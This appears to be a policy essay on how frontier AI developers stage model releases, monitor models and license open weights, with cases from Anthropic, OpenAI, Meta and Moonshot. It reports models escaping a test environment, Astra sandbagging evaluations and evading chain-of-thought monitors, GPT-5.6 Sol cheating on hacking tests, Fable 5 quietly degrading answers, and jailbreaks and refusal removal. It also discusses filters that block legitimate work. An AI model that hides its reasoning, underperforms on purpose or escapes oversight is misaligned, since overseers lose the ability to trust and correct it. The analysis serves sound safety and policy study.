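The restrictions affected biologists most. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, so it temporarily diverted most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The same skills can help a researcher design a gene therapy or a dangerous virus. They are also valuable, since Anthropic's own protein designers said that Mythos 5 had made parts of their drug design work about ten times faster. The classifiers also blocked security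 tasks that are useful for both attack and defence, and Anthropic recommended that security workers use Opus 4.8 through its verification programme instead.

Most people interrupted by such filters are probably harmless. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is malicious and 5% of sessions trigger a fallback, then a million sessions would produce 50,000 fallbacks, of which at most 100 could involve malicious users. At least 499 of every 500 interruptions would affect someone who meant no harm. This would explain the complaints, but the filters may still be worthwhile if they prevent a serious attack, such as one that shuts down a power station.

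Anthropic admitted that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. In the company's defence, biologists whose requests went to Opus 4.8 were no worse off than before the launch; their complaint was that they had missed an improvement other customers received. Anthropic has since relaxed some of the limits, and the next version, Fable 5.1, can look for vulnerabilities in source code.

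Anthropic's main answer for specialists is trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted. At launch, the defenders who already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for a small number of life scientists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so that users got only the abilities their work required. Vetting enough people is difficult. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that there was no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5. A well-known company will probably get approval more easily than a lone researcher.

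Two of the limits also protected Anthropic from competitors. One classifier screened for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a rival model. Another safeguard covered requests related to building advanced language models. At first, Anthropic had Fable 5 give worse answers to these requests without telling users. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and within two days Anthropic had replaced it with a fallback that users could see. The newsletter The Batch still objected in *Behold Mythos!*, comparing the limit to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build competing software.

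Anthropic's reason for the limit was that the model could speed up other developers whose systems would be just as dangerous but might have weaker safeguards. This is a real safety concern, but the limit also suits Anthropic commercially, so the motive isn't clear from the limit alone. Anthropic offered or planned exemptions for vetted security workers and biologists, but announced none for AI developers with good safeguards. If safety were its only concern, it would probably have offered or planned an exemption for them too. Anthropic could reply that judging a rival's safeguards is much harder than checking a biologist's employer.

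### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI did not offer Astra as a research preview. The equivalent period ran from 7 August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in the model, to 3 September, when it began releasing it. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its other models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Its safety work on Astra therefore had to address what the model might do on its own as well as what customers might do with it.

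OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that point and resumed on 28 August.

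Much of the new work was on monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and refer anything worrying to more thorough automated systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It set up a similar system for customers who use Astra with tools, so monitoring continued to need extra computing power after release.

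By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer. OpenAI had also trained it to refuse forbidden requests more reliably. On the company's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

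Besides the model's refusals, OpenAI used classifiers, looked for abuse after the fact, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. If a second layer caught 90% of what got past the first, fewer than 1% of harmful requests would succeed. This assumes the two layers fail independently, but a request worded cleverly enough to get past the model may also be more likely than average to get past a classifier.

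OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in phases. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI started with businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. A few days is very little time for that. However, OpenAI held back the most advanced cyber abilities for longer. It gave them at first only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

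The safeguards again created problems for honest users. OpenAI warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, especially when the model was running for a long time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing.

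The most troubling result concerned monitoring, which relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to deliberately underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

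OpenAI had told Astra to evade monitoring in these tests, so they show its ability to do so rather than its tendency. In other tests, Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. For instance, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

If a model can hide what it is doing, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere, particularly if it can tell it is being tested. This doesn't weaken the Critical finding, because a model can't fake a working attack, although it can pretend to be worse at hacking than it is. OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious but released the model with the monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

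### The developer marks its own work

These three releases followed a similar sequence. The developer first kept the model to itself or a limited group, identified the main dangers and added restrictions. It tested those restrictions and then started selling, planning to refine them once it had more evidence from customers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said their 2026 filters were stricter at launch than they ultimately wanted. A developer can easily loosen a filter that annoys customers, so it makes sense to start strict rather than risk allowing an attack that can't be undone.

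The weakness of this work is that the developer sets the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. OpenAI measured DALL·E 2's low rate of violations with its own detection system and the twelvefold improvement in diversity with its own evaluation. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5 in-house, and its own Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on how the model changed the company's assessment of risk. OpenAI defined "Critical", built the jailbreak tests and concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

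It makes sense for developers to do much of this work because they know their models best and can test versions that would be dangerous to share. Both companies also published unfavourable results, such as the UK institute's quick progress against Fable 5 and the decline in Astra's monitorability. A company rigging its tests would probably have left these out, which is a reason to trust the measurements.

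These results are a weaker reason to trust the decision to release, because neither company had published a figure that its safeguards had to reach. Anthropic's condition in April was that they should "reliably prevent misuse", but it didn't define "reliably". Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% would meet a 90% requirement but not a 95% one. Without a figure set in advance, a company can only show that the new model is better than the old one, and even a large improvement may not be enough if the new model is much more capable.

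Commercial pressure makes this more worrying. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing papers for a stock market listing, although Penn attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom said that the length and robustness of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally. The time available has also shortened. OpenAI spent just over three months on the DALL·E 2 preview, while nine weeks separated Mythos Preview from Fable 5, and less than four weeks passed between the first warning about Astra and its release. The comparison is rough, since both companies were building on safeguards from earlier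 models, but a developer's experience doesn't allow outside testers to work faster.

A developer could deal with part of the problem by publishing its pass mark before testing starts and letting outside testers finish before it sells the model. This would delay the release. If Anthropic had waited for the UK institute, customers would have got Fable 5 later, perhaps by several weeks, but they lost access to it for 19 days anyway during the June suspension.

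## What must be settled before model weights are licensed for commercial use?

Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5, it could loosen the model's filters after launch and shut the whole service down in June. A developer that publishes weights can do neither. It also cannot see what people ask their copies to do, and they can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer can publish a safer version later, but users don't have to switch to it.

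A developer that licenses its weights therefore can't use most of the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2026, including traffic filters, account bans and vetted access. Licensees can install their own filters, and OpenAI told businesses in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some of them would need to do so to get the protection its hosted products have. But a licensee who plans to commit fraud won't install them. Against such a licensee, the only protection left is what the developer has built into the weights or kept out of them, and it has to survive attempts to undo it.

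Before licensing weights for commercial use, a developer needs to find out what the most dangerous modified version of the model could do, and decide whether it can accept that risk permanently.

### LLaMA's research-only release

LLaMA, which Meta released to approved researchers in February 2023, came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta said it chose a noncommercial licence to prevent misuse. The release was also partly meant to improve safety. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, expressed the hope that sharing them would help others make such models more robust and less toxic or biased. The models were unusually good for their size. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large, so LLaMA suited laboratories, and anyone else, with limited hardware.

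The vetting mattered only until the leak about a week later, because Meta's takedown requests could not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had considered offering access through an API instead, and whether it had rules for deciding that a model should not be public. They also wrote that ChatGPT refused a request for a note in which someone's son asks for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA produced the note.

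That example is weak evidence of harm, since any fraudster can write such a note without help. The senators' better argument was that Meta should have expected the weights to spread. On this view, a developer should assess a research release of weights as if it were a public release.

VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, and that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Later that month, it reported that Meta was working on a commercial release despite the senators' questions.

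### Llama 2

Meta trained new models from scratch instead of just changing the licence on LLaMA. Touvron, Martin and colleagues explain in *Llama 2* (2023) that Meta used 2 trillion tokens of text, 40% more than before. It then trained copies of the new models further to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, and called the results Llama 2-Chat. Starting again let Meta do safety work that would have been pointless on LLaMA, because people already had the old weights.

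Meta trained Llama 2-Chat for safety in three stages. First, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad answers, along with the safe answers the model should give. After a few thousand of these, Meta found that the model often wrote more detailed safe answers than the annotators did. It then asked the annotators to compare several of the model's answers and choose the safest. It used their choices to train a second model to score answers, and trained Llama 2-Chat to produce answers that scored highly. Finally, it put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before difficult prompts, collected the better answers this produced, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

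Meta also recruited more than 350 people for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Early on, the testers found that asking for a song or story often got round a refusal. Meta used their successful attacks as training material and repeated the exercise over several months. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version when it released the others, because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Waiting was a sensible precaution because Meta could not have recalled the model once it was released.

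For the main safety test, Meta used about 2,000 hostile prompts. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it broke the rules. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and Falcon, a rival open model, both broke the rules roughly 4% of the time. Falcon's rate was low partly because it gave very short answers, which were also less helpful. Touvron and colleagues warned that the prompts covered only some situations, that the ratings were subjective, and that the standards probably favoured Meta's own models. All the tests were in English.

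A 4% rate is also less reassuring for weights than for a hosted model. If every new wording of a request had an independent 4% chance of working, someone who tried 17 wordings would have an even chance of getting a harmful answer. A hosted service might block the account after the failed attempts, but nobody else sees them when the model runs on a private computer.

Meta also released Llama 2's base models, which had no safety training, for research and commercial use, so people who wanted a model without that training did not have to get around it. Meta had deliberately left toxic text in the base models' training data, partly so that developers could use the models to detect hate speech, and partly because aggressive filtering can remove some groups of people from the data, as OpenAI found with women in DALL·E 2. On a standard benchmark, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6%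 of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Meta told developers to do substantial safety training of their own before deploying the base models.

A good reason to publish the base models was that researchers and companies often want to adapt a model that nobody has yet trained to behave in a particular way. Llama 2-Chat also helped the many businesses that just wanted a well-behaved chatbot, but its refusals did little to restrain anyone determined to misuse Llama 2. A stronger defence of the release is that the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous. Meta's testers checked whether it could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and Touvron and colleagues described the findings as marginal.

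### gpt-oss and the worst version a user could make

OpenAI tested that defence much more directly before it released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. It released two models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first made a deliberately dangerous version of the larger model, which it did not release.

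They pointed out that developers of other open models had judged the possible harm by how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Attackers can remove the refusals, so it is more useful to know what the model could do without them. Refusals matter much less if the model can't help someone make a biological weapon even after experts have trained it to try, but if it can, refusing every unsafe request on release day doesn't make it safe.

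"Worst" needs some limit, because attackers with unlimited resources could build their own model. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which could train gpt-oss further but could not build an equally good model from scratch. They played the part of this group, using OpenAI's own best training methods. They got the model's refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general abilities, then trained one version to do better at biology using a web browser and another to do better at hacking.

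OpenAI compared these versions with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's four tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run further tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. With browsing, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

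The extra training in hacking made little difference. The altered model still did worse than o3, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the altered model's failures came from general faults, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. This was reassuring about gpt-oss but not about later models, because developers were working hard to fix those faults for ordinary customers.

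OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching it. Wallace and colleagues said these findings contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on its method and published both the recommendations it adopted and those it rejected.

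The comparison was cautious in that OpenAI did not give the other open models the same harmful training, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But OpenAI may also have underestimated what attackers could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that better tools might have improved the results.

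A worst-case test also goes out of date. People will still have the August 2025 weights when someone invents a better way to train them, and OpenAI will have no way to respond. This matters less if stronger open models have appeared by then, because attackers will probably use those instead. But a steady supply of stronger open models is also dangerous, because small increases in risk add up. Wallace and colleagues therefore suggested that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

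### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model fails such a test, more refusal training won't help, because the test assumes that attackers can remove refusals. The developer can keep the weights private or train a model that never learns the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the second option by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted models that knew little about weapons-related biology but were otherwise normal. A simple program searched every training document for a list of suspect terms and passed about 92% without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the rest. In a milder one, they used a classifier to keep harmless documents for the last stage of training, which roughly halved the share removed at that stage, to about 5%. The filtering used less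 than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of this knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted this training, whereas attackers can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps.

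Companies that license a model often train it on their own documents to suit it to their business. When the researchers trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking, a leading alternative safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working. The filtered models showed no gain in harmful knowledge. Well-meaning customers might therefore disable a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

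However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt or that the model finds through a search tool. The researchers note that the user could then have read the same material without the model. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. The models were small, and the tests mostly measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a project.

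The training attack was also cheap, taking about 17 hours on two processors, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most. The attackers OpenAI imagined could spend millions. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence that filtering resists attack better than the alternatives, but it does not show that filtering would stop a well-funded group.

OpenAI had less success when it filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. This is possibly because half of a large dataset is still plenty to learn from. If so, a developer has to remove nearly everything on a topic to make a difference, which is easier for a narrow subject such as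 altering viruses than for one that overlaps with skills customers pay for.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking overlaps with such skills more than most subjects do, since a model that is good at writing and repairing software already has much of what it needs to attack software. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to separate the two in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the exercises the model practised on, while trying to preserve general coding skills.

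Moonshot measured the effect by training a similar version without the cuts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this version solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's test of how well models exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Attackers who switched from K3 to the released version still got a model that solved more than twice as many of the tasks.

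Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. This may be one reason for the modest effect, since the base probably retained whatever it had already learned about hacking. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the beginning.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own account it succeeded, because the model scored below the best closed models and below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. The comparison with DeepSeek is fairer because both models are open, but Kimi's 81% applies only to the version Moonshot released. Someone with the weights could train it on the missing material, and if that brought it most of the way back to 90.5%, it would overtake DeepSeek's model. To rule this out, Moonshot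 would need to run the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Moonshot left about 12 days between opening its hosted service for K3.1 Pro and publishing the weights. For K3, in July, it planned a gap of 11 days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 before the weights were due. In a simulated attack on a computer network, K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed. The strongest open-weight model as of June had averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Such a gap lets outsiders test a finished model while the developer can still change its mind about releasing the weights. Eleven days is enough to measure a model's abilities, but probably not enough to retrain it if the results are bad.

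### The case for open weights

Publishing weights also has large benefits, some of which reduce risk. Even the two senators who criticised Meta accepted that open models let many more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. Researchers studying safeguards also need weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published all their models so that others could study what filtering does to them, which is much harder through a chat page. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

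The economic argument applies most directly to commercial licences, because a start-up needs one to sell a product built on the model, while researchers can study the model without one. Training the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which few small companies could afford. Small companies that have the weights and permission to sell what they build can compete without repeating that training.

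Local control is the third benefit. A hospital can run a model on its own computers and keep patients' records there. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as many laptops have. OpenAI suggested that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost often limit what people can use. Customers who hold the weights also don't have to worry that the developer will retire the model or, as happened with Fable 5, switch it off because of a government order. But the developer's inability to recall weights is a serious danger if the model is harmful.

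Some of these benefits don't require a developer to publish its most capable model. *Deep Ignorance* is useful research even though its models were small and weren't meant to match the best models of that size. A hospital that wants help summarising notes may not need a model that can break into a browser. A developer whose best model fails a worst-case test can therefore keep that model hosted and license the weights of a weaker one. Competition is harder to preserve this way, because a start-up limited to weaker weights will struggle against a company selling the best model. The weaker model also won't always be safe to publish, since Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

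## What can a licence forbid commercial users to do?

A developer can't recall published weights, but it can use a licence to set conditions on who may use them and how. In the licence, the developer claims rights over the model, such as copyright, and permits people to use it if they keep to certain terms. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) explains that the developer can sue someone who breaks the terms for breach of contract or for infringing its rights.

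Most developers want more from a licence than safety. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbids people to use the model to develop weapons, but it also has two terms that have little to do with protecting the public: the largest technology companies must ask Meta's permission before using the model, and users must cover Meta's costs if someone sues over what those users did.

### The permission and its limits

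A licence starts by granting permission. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) lets people use, copy, alter and distribute the model anywhere for free, subject to its conditions.

A non-commercial licence grants much less. The Chinese developer MiniMax lets anyone use its M2.7 model for non-commercial purposes, but its *Non-Commercial License* (2026) requires businesses to get written permission before any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". That includes selling a product that relies on the model, even if the seller has modified the model.

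This definition leaves some cases unclear. MiniMax allows free personal use, including writing software. In a discussion titled *license* on the model's download page, a user asked whether they would need permission to write a commercial app with M2.7's help. The app would not contain the model, but the work would still be for commercial advantage. A cautious company would ask MiniMax first.

A purpose limit like this mainly protects revenue, because the developer keeps the right to charge for commercial use. Like a research-only licence, it does little to stop deliberate misuse.

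### Forbidden uses

A behavioural-use clause forbids particular uses, whether or not anyone makes money from them. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that created the language model BLOOM, lists 13 such restrictions in its Open RAIL-M licence. For example, users may not use the model to harass people or give medical advice. Some restrictions depend on intent, such as the one on spreading false information "with the purpose of harming others". The restriction on discrimination also covers any use that has a discriminatory effect, so a company could break it by accident.

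Much of what Meta forbids is already illegal. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans terrorism, human trafficking, fraud and practising medicine without a licence. These clauses let Meta act against a user without waiting for the police, but they hardly change what a law-abiding company may do. Meta also bans military use, which goes further than the law because armies can legally use most software. MiniMax also bans "any military purpose". Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 has no list of forbidden uses and instead requires users to obey the law.

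A vague clause achieves little. Contractor and colleagues cite a well-known software licence that required people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and point out that most users can convince themselves they are not doing evil.

Their own proposals are more specific, and some are based on a model's known weaknesses. One model forecast the weather poorly outside the northeastern United States, where its training data came from, so they drafted a clause forbidding its use anywhere else. Another captioned images and always gave an answer, even for objects that weren't in its training data, so they drafted a ban on using it to identify things for visually impaired people. These clauses would protect the public from well-meaning customers who overestimate a model, who are probably also the customers most likely to read a licence.

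Developers can also remove restrictions when they adapt a licence. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* explains that Stability AI and its partner CompVis based a licence for image models such as Stable Diffusion on BigScience's, but deleted two restrictions. One required users to disclose that content was machine-generated, which illustrators might have found awkward. The other banned impersonating people without their consent, such as through deepfakes. That ban might have applied to satire, but it was also the clause that dealt most directly with forged photographs. The adapted licence still forbade harassment and defamation.

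### Keeping the safeguards in place

A licence can forbid users to tamper with a model's safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its Open Model License, NVIDIA automatically withdrew permission from anyone who bypassed a model's safety guardrail or made it less effective. That rule could have penalised a responsible company for replacing NVIDIA's filter with a better one. In the October version, NVIDIA (2025) withdraws permission only if the user removes a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

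The clause is still risky for honest licensees. Further training on ordinary text can weaken some safeguards, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found with circuit breaking. A company that trained a model on its own documents might therefore lose its permission without noticing that the safeguards had weakened.

NVIDIA has since written a more permissive agreement. The April 2026 version has no guardrail clause and no longer requires users to follow NVIDIA's ethics terms (NVIDIA, 2026). Between Llama 2 and Llama 4, Meta instead added a ban on intentionally removing safety measures. The ban is aimed at misuse, but as written it also covers a researcher who removes a model's refusals to find out what the model can do.

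Users can keep running an old model after its developer publishes a safer one, so BigScience's licence requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. The licence also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but this is impractical once users run their own copies.

Licences can also require warnings. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, companies must tell end users about any known dangers of the systems they build. This modest safety measure puts very little burden on an honest company.

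### Clauses about money and competitors

Some licences restrict companies based on their size. Meta required companies to request a separate licence for Llama 2 if their products had more than 700 million monthly users, and could refuse for any reason. It counted users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that later grew past 700 million would not need to ask. The clause applied only to companies that were already that large, which suggests Meta's main concern was competition.

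Moonshot's limit for Kimi K3 is much lower and continues to apply after the release. A company that hosts models for other businesses must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. The limit applies to all their revenue, not just income from hosting, so a large company with a tiny hosting business would exceed it. A company that uses the model only internally is exempt.

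This clause is about revenue. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few customers will run it themselves and most will rent it from a hosting company. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that Moonshot has already signed revenue-sharing deals with smaller cloud platforms. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, required only that very successful products display the model's name.

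Developers also restrict what people do with a model's output. Meta banned users from improving any other large language model with Llama 2's output, which made it harder for competitors to copy Llama's abilities cheaply. Meta later replaced the ban with a naming rule. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who uses the model or its output to improve another model and then distributes that model must give it a name that begins with "Llama". The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the rule. NVIDIA's Community Model License forbids people to use NVIDIA's models to improve other companies' models without its written agreement.

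BigScience regulated the same practice for a safety reason. Its licence allows people to train a new model to imitate the original, but treats the new model as a derivative, so the same uses are forbidden. Otherwise, someone could escape the restrictions by making a close copy.

Attribution clauses mainly give the model's developer free advertising. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, companies must display "Built with Llama" on a product's website, interface or documentation. Moonshot requires similar attribution for products that use Kimi K3 and have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Attribution may also help an injured customer or a regulator identify which model a product uses.

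Territorial limits can protect a developer from laws it dislikes. Llama 4's policy gives no rights in its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. But Europeans may use finished products that contain the models, so a Berlin company can buy an app that an American company built on one of them but can't build its own. The exclusion does not make the models any safer for Europeans. Meta had earlier blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for withholding a multimodal model, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*.

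### Terms for the next user, and who pays

A licence binds the company that accepts it, but that company may pass the model to others. A flow-down clause obliges it to impose the same restrictions on them. Under BigScience's strict version, a company must include the forbidden uses "as an enforceable provision" in its own agreements, give recipients a copy of the licence, and require all its users to comply. BigScience counts hosting as a form of distribution, so the restrictions also bind people who only use the model through a website.

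Meta's flow-down clause is looser. Anyone who passes Llama 2 on must include the licence, and users promise not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes. The licence sets no standard for how closely a company must watch its customers to keep that promise. Flow-down clauses serve safety when they pass on a list of forbidden uses, but a developer can also use them to pass on its commercial terms.

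Other clauses set out who pays when something goes wrong. Developers nearly always provide a model "as is", with no promise that it works or suits any purpose, and say they are not liable for damage. Some also require an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's losses if someone else sues it. Under the Llama 2 licence, a company that used the model to build a faulty product would have to cover claims against Meta arising from that use. BigScience requires an indemnity only from companies that choose to offer their own customers a warranty or similar protection. These terms protect the developer financially, and they also give a company that expects to pay for its mistakes a reason to avoid them. Courts may not enforce all of these terms.

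NVIDIA's 2026 agreement dropped the guardrail clause, which had required users to maintain safeguards, but kept the indemnity. Users must still pay if their use of the model leads to a claim against NVIDIA.

A termination clause sets out when permission to use the model ends. Meta can withdraw the Llama 2 licence from anyone who breaks its terms, and they must then delete the model. The licence also ends automatically for anyone who sues claiming that Llama 2 or its output infringes their intellectual property. That condition protects Meta rather than the public. For example, a publisher that sued over its books would have to stop using the model.

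A business that builds a product on a model wants permission that lasts. NVIDIA's 2026 agreement and BigScience's licence both call the permission they grant "irrevocable". BigScience's licence has no clause ending it for misuse, but BigScience could still argue that the permission never covered a forbidden use. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the licence's drafting, questions what users of the licence expect it to achieve between perfect obedience and giving "every would-be abuser legal comfort".

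### AlphaFold 3 and non-commercial licences

Non-commercial licences can be much stricter than MiniMax's. Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. Isomorphic uses the model to discover drugs. At first, researchers could use it only through a website with limited features. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that Google DeepMind defended this as a balance between research access and "protecting commercial interests". Scientists objected that they couldn't reproduce the results, and Google DeepMind later released the code.

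The weights for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* are still available only on request. According to the access form, applicants must belong to a non-commercial organisation, such as a university or government body, and Google can refuse anyone. Even a university scientist may not use the model for research on behalf of a company. MiniMax's restrictions depend mainly on the purpose of the use, while Google's also depend on the user's employer, which is easier to check.

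Google's terms cover AlphaFold 3's predictions as well as its weights. Scientists can publish the predictions, but must tell readers that Google's terms apply to any further use of them. Nobody may use the predictions commercially or to train a similar model. A drug company therefore can't avoid the licence's restrictions by asking a university to run the model for it. By contrast, when OpenAI started charging for DALL·E 2, it let people sell the images they had made.

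Each file of weights contains an identifier linked to the application, so Google could probably trace a leaked copy to the applicant. People may use the weights only if they got them directly from Google, so anyone who downloaded a leaked copy would have no permission to use it. These measures could help with both safety and trade secrets. The bans on commercial use and on training similar models look mainly commercial, since they protect Isomorphic's business.

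### Responsible AI Licenses and ImpACT

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, restrict harmful uses rather than commercial use itself. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* traces the movement to 2019. Contractor and colleagues argued that companies' ethical guidelines were hard to enforce, and that writing them into licences would give them legal force. An "Open" RAIL, such as BigScience's, lets people use and share the model free of charge, including commercially, as long as they pass on the restrictions. Other RAILs permit only research.

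The many versions of behavioural-use clauses make it harder for companies to know what they have agreed to. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends standard wording, with room for changes in fields such as medicine.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, tried to set stricter licence terms for riskier models and datasets. *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, by Dumas, Nam and colleagues, describes three licences, for low, medium and high risk. Ai2's lawyers, ethicists and scientists would score each model or dataset on how likely it was to cause various harms, such as discrimination or fraud, and how bad those harms would be. They would also consider how novel it was. A dataset of health records would therefore get stricter terms than a dataset of public web pages.

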